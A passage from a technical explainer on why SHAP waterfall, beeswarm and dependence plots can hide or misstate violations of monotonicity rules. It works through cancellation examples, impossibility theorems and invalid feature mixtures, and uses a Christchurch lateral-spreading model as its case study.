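A short bar does not always mean that a feature has little effect at that input. A SHAP value is an average, and large positive and negative contributions can cancel. Consider a model with two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 0 \\ -x_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 1 \end{cases}$$

Let $x_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $x_2$ be independent of it and equal to 1 in 5% of cases. For instance, $x_1$ could be a rescaled measure of shaking and $x_2$ a marker for a rare type of ground. Suppose the rule is that the output must not fall when $x_1$ rises. The model satisfies this rule except when $x_2 = 1$, where the output has a slope of −1 in $x_1$.

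At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ the output is −1. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 |
| $x_2$ | 0 |
| Both | −1 |

Adding $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.90, while adding it after $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.05. The contributions of $x_2$ are 0 and −1.90, which average −0.95. A waterfall plot would therefore attribute almost the whole prediction to $x_2$ and show a barely visible bar for $x_1$. Yet lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0 would raise the output from −1 to 0.

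The bar gets shorter as the subgroup gets rarer. If a share $q$ of cases has $x_2 = 1$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ in that subgroup is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2q)\,x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x_1) = -q\,x_1$$

while the model's slope there stays at −1. With two equal groups, the SHAP value would show half of the real slope. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) has an example of such halving, in which a feature with slopes of 3 and −3 in two regions gets SHAP slopes of 1.5 and −1.5. With a subgroup of 5%, only a twentieth of the slope is left, and if the subgroup's slope were −0.5, the bar at $x_1 = 1$ would even be positive. Violations in rare subgroups also cost little accuracy, so a test score and a waterfall plot can both miss the same fault.

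Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, explain this in general by splitting a model into main effects, which depend on one feature each, and interactions between two or more features. They prove that an interventional SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus half of each two-feature interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on. In the example above, $x_1$ has a main effect of 0.90 and an interaction with $x_2$ of −1.90, so its SHAP value is 0.90 − 1.90/2 = −0.05.

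One example is the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. But with $x_2$ held at −0.7, the function reduces to $-0.4x_1 - 0.7$, so raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 0.4 even though the waterfall plot would show no bar for $x_1$.

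This is consistent with the properties that define Shapley values. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that those properties guarantee a value of zero for a feature that never contributes anything, but not that a feature with a value of zero has no effect. Discussing a causal version of SHAP, they add that they know of no evidence that effects often cancel in this way in practice.

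The groundwater bar could therefore be small (−0.12) because groundwater has little effect on the model's output whatever else is known about the site, or because it has larger effects in opposite directions that nearly cancel. The bar alone can't show which is the case, but running the model on the same site with other groundwater depths can.

### How much the site's own values count

A rule about changing one feature at a site concerns the model's behaviour while all the other features keep their actual values. In Shapley's formula, only one set $S$ matches that situation, the set of all the other features. With $d$ features it has $d - 1$ members, so its weight is

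$$\frac{(d-1)!\;0!}{d!} = \frac{1}{d}$$

The same result follows from the orders of arrival, since each feature comes last in one order out of $d$.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, write the Shapley value in a form that makes this easy to see:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ when $j - 1$ of the other features are already known. Only the last term, $\Delta_d$, keeps every other feature at its actual value. For interventional SHAP, $\Delta_d$ is the model's output at the site minus the average output when feature $i$ alone takes values from the background data. If an effect appears only in this term, the bar shows $1/d$ of the effect. This fraction is a quarter in Kumar's model, a fifth in the five-feature model of Hsiao and colleagues, and just over 1% in a model with 79 features.

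The other features split the rest of such an effect equally. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ as a simple example, with independent features that have mean zero and all equal 1 at the input. Each feature gets a SHAP value of 1, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ share their joint effect of 2. However, changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ alone changes the output twice as much as changing $X_1$ by the same amount. Features with bars of equal length can therefore have quite different effects.

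Kwon and Zou criticise the equal weighting for another reason, which applies even to models without interactions. They studied linear models of two correlated features, using conditional SHAP. At some inputs, the feature with the larger SHAP value gave the worse estimate of the prediction when only that feature was known. Such inputs became more common as the correlation increased. How well a feature estimates the prediction is a different question from whether the model follows a domain rule, but this result is another reason not to skip a feature because of its rank.

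The $1/d$ weight also means that a model can be repaired at this site without its groundwater bar reaching the required −2.43. Suppose someone lowers the output of Kumar's model by 2.31, but only in a tiny region around the site. Replacing even one of the site's four values with a background value nearly always moves the input outside this region, so the expected outputs hardly change until all four features are known. Each bar then drops by a quarter of 2.31, or about 0.58. The output is again zero, but the groundwater bar is only −0.70.

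The output at this site can therefore satisfy the rule with a groundwater bar of either −0.70 or −2.4. The −2.4 bar comes from a model in which deep groundwater lowers the prediction whatever the other features are, while the −0.70 bar comes from a patch that would not fix violations at other sites with deep groundwater.

### A procedure for reading the plot

For an auditor with a rule to check, the following order works better than reading from the longest bar down:

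1. Compare the output with the rule before looking at the bars. According to SHAP's guide to the plot, the grey text beside each feature's name gives its value. For a threshold or compound rule, this step decides whether the input breaks the rule.
2. Find the bar of the feature that the rule is about, whatever its rank. In a model with many features it may be inside the merged bar at the bottom, but the `max_display` setting in SHAP's function reference can be raised until every feature has its own row. This matters because a merged bar is a sum, and it can be close to zero when the bars inside it have opposite signs.
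3. Subtract the output from that bar to get the required bar, and compare the two. For a compound rule, add up the bars of the features in its condition first. One of Kumar's counterexamples to rule C, at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, has an output of +0.169, so the distance and shaking bars together would have to be lower by 0.169.
4. Compare the feature's bar with its bars at other inputs. In the model of Hsiao and colleagues, who became suspicious of shaking by making such comparisons, groundwater has a bar of +0.61 at a site where it is 1.82 m deep and +0.31 at one where it is 2 m deep. If bars in the same model change little between shallow and very deep groundwater, the auditor has a reason to test groundwater directly.

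Real sites usually differ in several features, so a difference between their bars for one feature may come from the others. Changing a single value in a copy of one site gives a cleaner comparison, provided the auditor compares the outputs as well as the bars. In the cancellation example, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 in the rare subgroup raises the output from −1 to −0.5. The bar for $x_1$ moves only from −0.05 to −0.025, while the bar for $x_2$ moves from −0.95 to −0.475, although $x_2$ has not changed.

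## Which inputs a SHAP value depends on, and what it therefore cannot show

A waterfall plot describes one site, but its bars depend on the model's outputs at many other inputs. In interventional SHAP, each of these inputs is a mixture that takes some feature values from the explained site and the rest from one background row. Suppose a background row has groundwater at 2 m, a free face 0.3 km away, a slope of 1% and shaking of 0.40 g. Replacing its groundwater depth and shaking with those of the site in Kumar's waterfall plot gives a mixture with groundwater at 5.65 m, a free face 0.3 km away, a slope of 1% and shaking of 0.51 g.

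With $d$ features there are $2^d$ ways to choose which values to keep. Keeping all of them gives the site itself, whatever the row, so each row adds at most $2^d - 1$ other inputs. With $n$ background rows, the SHAP values at one site therefore depend on the model at no more than

$$n(2^d - 1) + 1$$

inputs. For 4 features and 100 rows, that is 1,501. Fast algorithms for trees get the same SHAP values without running the model on every mixture, but the model's behaviour anywhere else still has no effect on the result.

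### Changing the model but not the plot

Suppose someone adds a tree to Kumar's model, and this tree returns 10 if groundwater is between 5.2 and 5.5 m deep and 0 otherwise. If neither the site nor any of the 100 rows has a depth in this range, no mixture does either, because each mixture takes its depth from the site or a row. The new tree then adds 0 at all 1,501 inputs, so the output, the base value and every bar stay the same. Yet the model now breaks rule A, because it predicts spreading throughout this range, except where its log-odds were previously below −10.

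A tree that returns −10 in this range would remove the violations there, and the waterfall plot would again stay the same. The plot could change only if the model's output changed at one or more of the 1,501 inputs. One of these inputs is the explained site, so if the site itself breaks rule A, C or D, its feature values and output still show the violation.

For rule B, the 1,501 inputs contain more evidence than the plot shows. For each background row, there are eight ways to choose where the other three features come from, and each gives a pair of inputs that differ only in shaking. Any of the resulting 800 pairs could prove that the model breaks the rule, but SHAP averages the differences in their outputs into a single bar. An auditor who runs the model on the mixtures and keeps the outputs can check each pair separately.

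Explaining more sites increases the count, but less than proportionally, because the background rows themselves are the same for every site. With $m$ explained inputs, SHAP depends on the model at no more than

$$mn(2^d - 2) + m + n$$

inputs. If an auditor explains all 7,291 Christchurch sites with 100 background rows, the limit is about 10.2 million. Kumar's grid search, which missed a violation, covered more than 150 times as many inputs.

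A large number of mixtures doesn't prevent the trick with the added tree. A model with 79 features and 100 background rows has up to $6 \times 10^{25}$ mixtures for a single explanation, but each feature takes at most 101 different values across them. The model's output between two neighbouring values can change in any way without affecting the explanation. Explaining many inputs narrows these gaps, but least where the data are sparse, as they are for deep groundwater in Christchurch.

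### Tree SHAP without background data

As first released, TreeExplainer used no background rows by default. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. It forms no mixtures, so the count above does not apply. Its SHAP values also depend on the structure of the trees, so they can differ between two models that return the same output for every input.

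Suppose a model returns 1 for sites with shallow groundwater and strong shaking, and 0 for all others. Half of the training sites have shallow groundwater, half have strong shaking, and 40% have both. A tree can compute this function by splitting on either feature first. For a site with shallow groundwater and strong shaking, the results are:

| | Tree splits on groundwater first | Tree splits on shaking first |
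|---|---|---|
| Average with nothing known | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average with groundwater known | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average with shaking known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of groundwater | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| SHAP value of shaking | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The argument about hidden changes therefore has to refer to training rows and leaves instead of mixtures. The added tree would still not change the plot if no training row had a groundwater depth between 5.2 and 5.5 m, because the algorithm would then give the leaf for that range a weight of zero.

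Ordinary training doesn't create empty leaves, but changes to leaf values can also cancel out. For a site with four features, the algorithm computes 16 averages, each a weighted sum of leaf values. Kumar's 100 trees have 2,380 leaves, so at least one tree has 24 or more. Its leaf values can be changed in at least eight independent ways without changing any of the 16 averages. Such a change would alter some of the model's predictions but not the site's waterfall plot, although it might not break or repair a given rule.

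### How much one explanation narrows down the model

As the added tree shows, a model that obeys a rule can have the same plot as one that breaks it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally how much an explanation adds for someone who knows only that a model $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$ and has already seen its prediction for an input $x_0$.

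They compare two sets of models. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every model in the class that makes the same prediction as $f$ at $x_0$. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that also have the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

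Here the $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a class can fit random labels. An informative explanation leaves a set of models that is less able to fit random labels.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, interventional SHAP is never informative. The proof assumes that outputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the data distribution has a density, so two random inputs almost never share a feature value. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the overall average output and the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can put each random input in a leaf so small that it contains no inputs of this kind. The tree can then fit any labels on the random inputs and still have the required average output and SHAP values.

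For trees with at most $K$ levels of splits, SHAP is informative once the number of random inputs is large enough, provided the density is positive everywhere. By local accuracy, the output and SHAP values at $x_0$ determine the average output. A tree with $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ leaves. If fitting the random labels takes all of them, none are left to adjust the tree's average. Then a tree in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ cannot fit some labels that a tree in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can.

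SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature curves, if each curve is a tree of unlimited depth. For such a model, the SHAP value is exactly the height of the feature's curve at $x_0$ relative to the curve's average, but one height doesn't determine the rest of the curve. An engineer who inspects an EBM can see the whole curve, and so learns much more about whether the model follows a monotonicity rule than from one SHAP value.

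An explanation can settle whether a model breaks a rule without being informative in the researchers' technical sense. As an earlier section showed, a negative interventional SHAP value for shaking proves that the model breaks rule B if the site's shaking is at least as strong as in every background row. This excludes every model that obeys the rule, but the remaining models may still be able to fit random labels as well as the full set could. The researchers conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from such explanations without assurances about the model or the explanation, which is a stronger claim than their definition supports.

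The negative results also hold for any number of explanations. Günther and colleagues still expect that more explanations could show whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, but they leave measuring this information to future work.

### Rising and falling models with the same bar

An auditor checking rule B may want to know only whether the output rises or falls as shaking increases near a site. Even this is too much to ask of a SHAP value in general. Consider two models that use only shaking, with straight lines between the outputs in this table:

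| Shaking | Model that obeys rule B | Model that breaks rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 g | −2 | −2 |
| 0.43 g | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.45 g (the site) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.47 g | +0.04 | −0.2 |
| 0.55 g | +0.2 | +0.2 |

If the background consists of two rows, at 0.35 and 0.55 g, both models average −0.9 over those rows and output 0 at the site. Shaking gets a SHAP value of +0.9 in both, although at the site one model's output rises with shaking and the other's falls.

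*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs always exist for a large family of methods and models. The theorem covers any method that, like SHAP, is both complete (another name for locally accurate) and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

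The theorem treats the auditor's task as a statistical test. The auditor sees only the attributions at one input and has to decide between two possible behaviours near it, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For every such test,

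$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% for both, so no test based on these attributions can beat guessing in the worst case.

The proof works the same way as the table. In a model that uses only one feature, that feature's attribution equals the output at the site minus the average output over the background data, by completeness. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the site, then raise or lower the output further away until the average gives the desired attribution. This requires some background data outside the neighbourhood of the site and a model class with enough piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. Tree ensembles don't meet the second condition because their outputs change in steps, but replacing the lines in the table with steps gives the same result for them.

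### Zero for a relevant feature, credit for an irrelevant one

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva reported classifiers in which SHAP gives zero to features that determine the prediction and a non-zero value to features that do not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extend the result to models with continuous outputs and give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two features, each 0 or 1, and a parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the outputs are:

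| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$. A feature counts as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, but knowing only $x_2$ does not. The only minimal set is therefore $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

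If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected output is 0 with nothing known, 1 if $x_1$ is known, 2 if $x_2$ is known and 1 if both are known. The SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 1$$

SHAP assigns zero to the relevant feature and the entire attribution to the irrelevant one. Conditional SHAP would give the same values because the features are independent.

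The SHAP value for $x_2$ is defensible, since $x_2$ affects the output when $x_1 = 0$, and SHAP averages over cases in which $x_1$ is unknown. But suppose the rule is that the output must not fall when $x_1$ rises. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the model breaks the rule at an input where the SHAP value for $x_1$ is zero. Changing $x_2$ at that input has no effect, although its SHAP value is +1.

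Létoffé and colleagues prove that for any number of yes-or-no features from three upwards, some classifier gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero SHAP value. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute SHAP value. They also construct a continuous model with the same problem, in which there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, and argue that an infinitely differentiable version has the problem too.

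### Worst cases and real models

One could object that these theorems are about worst cases. They show that SHAP fails for at least one model in a class, and the auditor's model may not be one where it fails.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for certain backgrounds, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether increasing it raised the output. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP values predicted this about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's gradient,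 sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets. The failure therefore also occurs in trained neural networks, although these experiments didn't include tree ensembles like Kumar's.

A SHAP value can show much more about a model that is known to be simple. In the earlier linear example, shaking had a SHAP value of +1.0 at a site 0.10 g above the average. Someone who knows that the model is linear can divide 1.0 by 0.10 g to get the coefficient, +10 per g, and its positive sign proves that the model obeys rule B everywhere. The same SHAP value from an unrestricted model would not show whether that model obeys the rule everywhere.

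It's less clear how much the result for shallow trees helps with an ensemble. The sum of 100 trees is equivalent to one tree that may be hundreds of levels deep. Its depth is limited, so SHAP is informative in principle, but the proof uses at least $2^K$ random inputs, which is far too many to evaluate if $K$ is in the hundreds. An informative explanation can also be hard to interpret. The four-row table above is a tree with two levels, and after rescaling its outputs it belongs to a class in which SHAP is informative, but a reader who takes a bar of zero to mean "no effect" would still be wrong.

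Smoothness doesn't solve the problem either, because the impossibility theorem and the examples of misplaced credit still hold for networks with a limit on their steepness. Günther and colleagues suggest adding a guarantee of local stability, which limits how quickly the explanation changes within a stated distance of the input. They prove that this makes explanations informative for differentiable models with bounded gradients, but only when the explanation is the gradient, not SHAP values.

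These results matter most to someone who sees explanations but cannot run the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors in this position, who receive only predictions and explanations for a sample of inputs. They prove that checking whether explanations approximate the model in a small region can take an impractically large number of examples, especially with many features. They recommend giving auditors more access to the model. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region, but the recommendation applies equally to it.

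An auditor with access to the model can test its behaviour directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a model responds to a small change in any of ten features, assuming a known limit on how steeply its output can change. About 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Mixtures that cannot exist

Interventional SHAP has a further difficulty if the features depend on each other, because the SHAP values can then depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. Suppose one record of network traffic has minimum, mean and maximum packet lengths of 40, 60 and 80 bytes, and another has 500, 700 and 1,500. A mixture that takes the mean from the first record and the other values from the second has a minimum of 500 bytes but a mean of 60, which is impossible.

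*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Orojo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that detect attacks on computer networks. It states rules that valid records must satisfy, for example that TCP-specific fields are zero for other protocols. These rules are about inputs, unlike domain rules, which are about outputs.

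If an explanation method queries a model only on valid inputs, it must give the same explanation for any two models that behave identically on all valid inputs. The method starts with the same input for both models, gets the same output, and so chooses the same next input, continuing this way until it returns the same result. If the method also queries invalid inputs, the explanations may differ even though the models agree on every record that could exist.

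Günther and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features always have equal values in the data. A model's SHAP values still depend on its outputs for unequal values, even though those outputs never affect a real prediction. Developers can also build harmful models whose attributions look harmless.

To see how much valid inputs matter in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard explanations with protocol-aware ones on four datasets. The protocol-aware version of SHAP used only harmless traffic as background data. For KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, it also repaired invalid mixtures before running the model. As a measure of quality, they replaced the top-ranked features with average values and correlated the resulting drop in the model's score with the size of the SHAP values. Averaged over the datasets, the correlations were:

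| Model | Standard SHAP | Protocol-aware SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Only XGBoost shows a clear improvement, and it cannot be attributed to the repair of mixtures because the background data also changed. The versions of SHAP for trees and neural networks had no repair step. The researchers also did not measure how many mixtures broke the rules, and replacing features with averages can create impossible records. The study therefore shows that invalid inputs can change an explanation, but not how much they usually change it.

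Repairing mixtures makes monotonicity rules harder to check. The program may have to change several features at once to make a mixture valid, so two repaired mixtures that were meant to differ in one feature may differ in others too. A negative bar then no longer proves a violation, even where the feature is at its highest value.

Impossible mixtures are less of a problem in the Christchurch case, because any mixture of two sites in Kumar's box is also in the box. The rules therefore cover it, however geologically unlikely it is.

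### Credit for features the model ignores

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible mixtures, but it can give a feature credit for what it reveals about another feature. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, derive the amount for a model $g(B)$ that uses feature $B$ and ignores feature $R$:

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

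If $R$ becomes known before $B$, it changes the expected output by the difference in brackets. If $B$ is already known, $R$ does not change the expected output. The SHAP value of $R$ is the average of these two changes.

This could cause a false alarm about rule B. Suppose a model uses only elevation and returns −1 on high ground and +1 on low ground, and half of the sites are on each. Its output does not depend on shaking, so it does not break the rule. If 80% of the strongly shaken sites are on high ground, the expected output given strong shaking is −0.6, and shaking gets a conditional SHAP value of −0.3 at those sites. In a region where 80% of the strongly shaken sites are on low ground, shaking would get +0.3 for the same model. Interventional SHAP gives shaking a value of zero in both regions. A negative conditional SHAP value therefore does not prove that a model breaks rule B, even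 at the most strongly shaken site.

Duplicated information has a similar effect. If $m$ features contain the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each $1/m$ of the credit. This is because the first of them to become known gets all the credit, and each is first with probability $1/m$. Adding a column for groundwater depth in feet beside the one in metres would halve the conditional SHAP value of the original column, even if the model never used the new one.

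Mohseni and colleagues tested this on models that detect malicious Windows files. They trained LightGBM and XGBoost models, both tree ensembles, on three datasets, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.953 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then added exact copies of 20 features to EMBER-2018. With LightGBM, the total credit of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a 49.5% drop, close to the 50% that the formula predicts for pairs of identical features.

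With between 0 and 100 copies, groups of features lost an average of 44.6% of their credit in LightGBM and 37.9% in XGBoost. The XGBoost results varied widely, with some groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining some.

The experiment is weaker support for the formula than the match suggests. The formula describes a fixed model that ignores the copies. The paper calls its detectors fixed, but it also explains the results by how the trees choose splits among the copies, which implies that the models were retrained with the copies included. The credit may therefore have moved because the new models used the copies. In either case, an auditor should look for columns that record the same quantity and add up their bars before concluding that that quantity has little influence.

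The malware study also criticises interventional SHAP, arguing that its mixtures do not resemble real files. The study proves that mixtures have a different distribution from the data when groups of features depend on each other. This does not make every mixture impossible, although the paper's wording suggests that it does. The measurements confirm the dependence. For example, byte frequencies, text strings and measures of randomness in a file are correlated in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS.

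Interventional SHAP is usually the better choice for checking a domain rule, because the rule is about how the model responds to its inputs and this variant never credits a feature that the model ignores. Conditional SHAP suits questions about what information a feature carries in the data, such as whether elevation could stand in for shaking. Some rules cover only inputs that can exist, as a rule about network traffic might. An auditor who finds a suspicious interventional SHAP value when checking such a rule should confirm that the combinations of feature values used to compute it are valid before treating it as evidence of a violation.

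## Finding a violation with beeswarm and dependence plots

One SHAP value shows little about how a model responds to a feature, but the values for thousands of sites can form a pattern that an engineer recognises as wrong. Hsiao and colleagues found the error in how their Christchurch model handled shaking this way. The error was not apparent from the test results, in which the model classified 84.21% of 975 sites correctly, with 67 false alarms and 87 missed cases.

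### From one odd bar to a pattern

The researchers began with waterfall plots for four sites, one for each combination of prediction and outcome. At site 56,297 the ground had moved 0.388 m, but the model gave only a 16% probability of spreading. They blamed this error on the distance column, which records the 2.1 km to the Avon River and leaves out a smaller stream nearby. The plot also had an oddly long bar for shaking. It was +0.4, the second longest in the plot, although the shaking was only 0.367 g. Two of the other sites had stronger shaking, 0.444 g and 0.473 g, but their bars were only +0.06 and +0.13.

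Those three sites also differ in their other features, which could explain the difference, so the researchers looked at a beeswarm plot of the whole dataset. Distance and groundwater looked right. SHAP values for distance were above +2 within 175 m of the river and below −2 beyond 1.71 km, and those for groundwater were positive where it was shallow and negative where it was deep. Slope and elevation had no clear direction. Many of the dots for shaking were on the wrong side. Strong shaking had large negative values, and a few sites with weak shaking had large positive ones.

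The bar chart ranked shaking first, at 0.84, but that value does not measure the violation. Based on the percentages in the paper, about 143 of the 5,204 training sites (less than 3%) had shaking above 0.52 g. Even if shaking had a SHAP value of −2 at all of them, they would account for only about 0.06 of the 0.84.

Two more waterfall plots, for sites 3,781 and 170, showed the pattern at its clearest:

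| Site | Shaking | SHAP value for shaking | Model predicts spreading | Ground spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56,297 | 0.367 g | +0.40 | No | Yes |
| 3,781 | 0.376 g | +1.29 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,138 | 0.444 g | +0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 43,457 | 0.473 g | +0.13 | No | No |
| 170 | 0.532 g | −2.05 | No | No |

The model gave site 170 a 22.8% probability of spreading. If the shaking bar had been zero and the other bars unchanged, the probability would have been 70%. The model's predictions for both sites were correct, so a search limited to its mistakes would have missed them. The shaking bars in the two waterfall plots have the same values as two of the dots in the beeswarm plot, so the waterfalls are not independent evidence. They do show the rest of each site's input, which the beeswarm plot does not.

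### Where the pattern lies

The dependence plot showed positive SHAP values concentrated at shaking levels around 0.37 g and a distinct cluster of negative values above 0.52 g. The paper is less clear about weaker shaking, because it also describes sites between 0.35 and 0.40 g as showing no spreading. A narrow group of positive values within that range could explain both statements.

The researchers then coloured the dots by elevation, which is strongly correlated with shaking in these data. Between 0.43 and 0.47 g, sites on high ground had higher SHAP values for shaking than sites on low ground. Between 0.47 and 0.50 g, the values were negative on high ground and positive on low ground. So as shaking passes 0.47 g, the values rise on low ground, as expected under rule B, but fall on high ground. An auditor should therefore look for a violation on high ground first. Without the colours,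 the two groups would look like a single cloud with a wide vertical spread.

Colour shows only roughly how much of the spread a second feature explains. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* offers a more exact method, SHAP interaction values, which separate each SHAP value into a main effect and interactions with other features. In a model of survival over 20 years, the dependence plot for blood pressure had a wide vertical spread. The main effect alone had very little spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the rest. The same split would show how much of the spread for shaking comes from elevation.

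Hsiao and colleagues trained a second model with four added measurements of soil strength and type. Shaking still had the longest bar, at 0.68, and its SHAP values showed the same unexpected trend. Leaving those measurements out of the first model therefore did not cause the trend.

### A line through the dots

Kumar drew a dependence plot for the four-feature model, with one dot for each test site. A black line shows the binned mean, the average SHAP value within each interval of shaking. The line drops sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g. Kumar's solver found a pair of inputs that confirms the suspected violation. They differ only in shaking, and the output falls by 0.15 when shaking rises from 0.42 to 0.52 g.

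According to Kumar, the line should rise throughout if the model obeys rule B. This is certain only if the effect of shaking does not depend on the other features. Otherwise the line can also fall because the sites in one interval differ from those in the next. The colours in Kumar's plot don't help to distinguish a violation from a difference between sites, because they show the SHAP value, which is already on the vertical axis. Colouring the dots by elevation would show whether high ground lowers the line here too. The model does not use elevation, but an auditor can colour the dots by any column of the data.

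The older partial dependence plot gives stronger evidence on this point. To draw it, the program sets shaking to the same level in every row, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other levels. If the model obeys rule B, no row's output can fall as shaking rises, so the average over those same rows can't fall either. A falling line therefore proves a violation, but the line can still rise when the output falls at a small group of sites.

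*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) used such plots on a model of prostate cancer survival. Clinicians expected predicted survival to fall steadily as each of three features rose, but the lines moved up and down. This happened in both dense and sparse regions of the training data, so an auditor should not search only the edges of the data.

### Whether waterfalls could have found it

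Kumar, who also worked on the 2024 study, writes that individual waterfall plots would not reveal the violation because each one looks reasonable. This holds for only some of the 2024 plots. A contribution of +0.06 at 0.444 g looks reasonable, and +0.4 at 0.367 g stood out only in comparison with other sites. But −2.05 at 0.532 g looks wrong on its own to an engineer who knows that few sites in the data shook harder.

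Finding that waterfall is harder. Hsiao and colleagues chose their first four sites to illustrate correct and incorrect predictions, and it was partly luck that one of them had a suspicious bar for shaking. An auditor picking waterfalls at random would need to open about 25 for an even chance of seeing a training site with shaking above 0.52 g. Comparing waterfalls can raise a suspicion, as it did in 2024, but a plot of all the sites shows the same pattern without anyone having to pick the right waterfalls.

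### What many explanations add

Plotting many explanations also shows whether a SHAP value is typical, which a waterfall plot of a single explanation cannot show. Günther and colleagues describe a heart-disease model in which age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, so this value is typical. In another of their examples, among the 50 patients most similar to the one being explained, some have positive values and others of nearly the same age have negative values.

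A wide vertical spread in a dependence plot has two common readings. Lundberg and colleagues attribute it to interactions, such as high blood pressure raising the predicted risk more for younger people. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which models background readings from a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope, treats wide scatter as a sign that the model has not learned a stable relationship. It recommends caution about any trend within such scatter, and notes that scatter is often greatest at the ends of a feature's range.

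These readings are compatible. If the SHAP values are exact, two sites with the same shaking can have different SHAP values for shaking only because their other features differ, so the spread always comes from interactions. Some interactions make physical sense, and others are noise that the model has fitted. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, give an example of what seems to be a physically sensible interaction. In their model, the SHAP values for a feature that summarises soil type are small where groundwater is deep, which is plausible because soil above the water table can't liquefy.

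### What the plots lose

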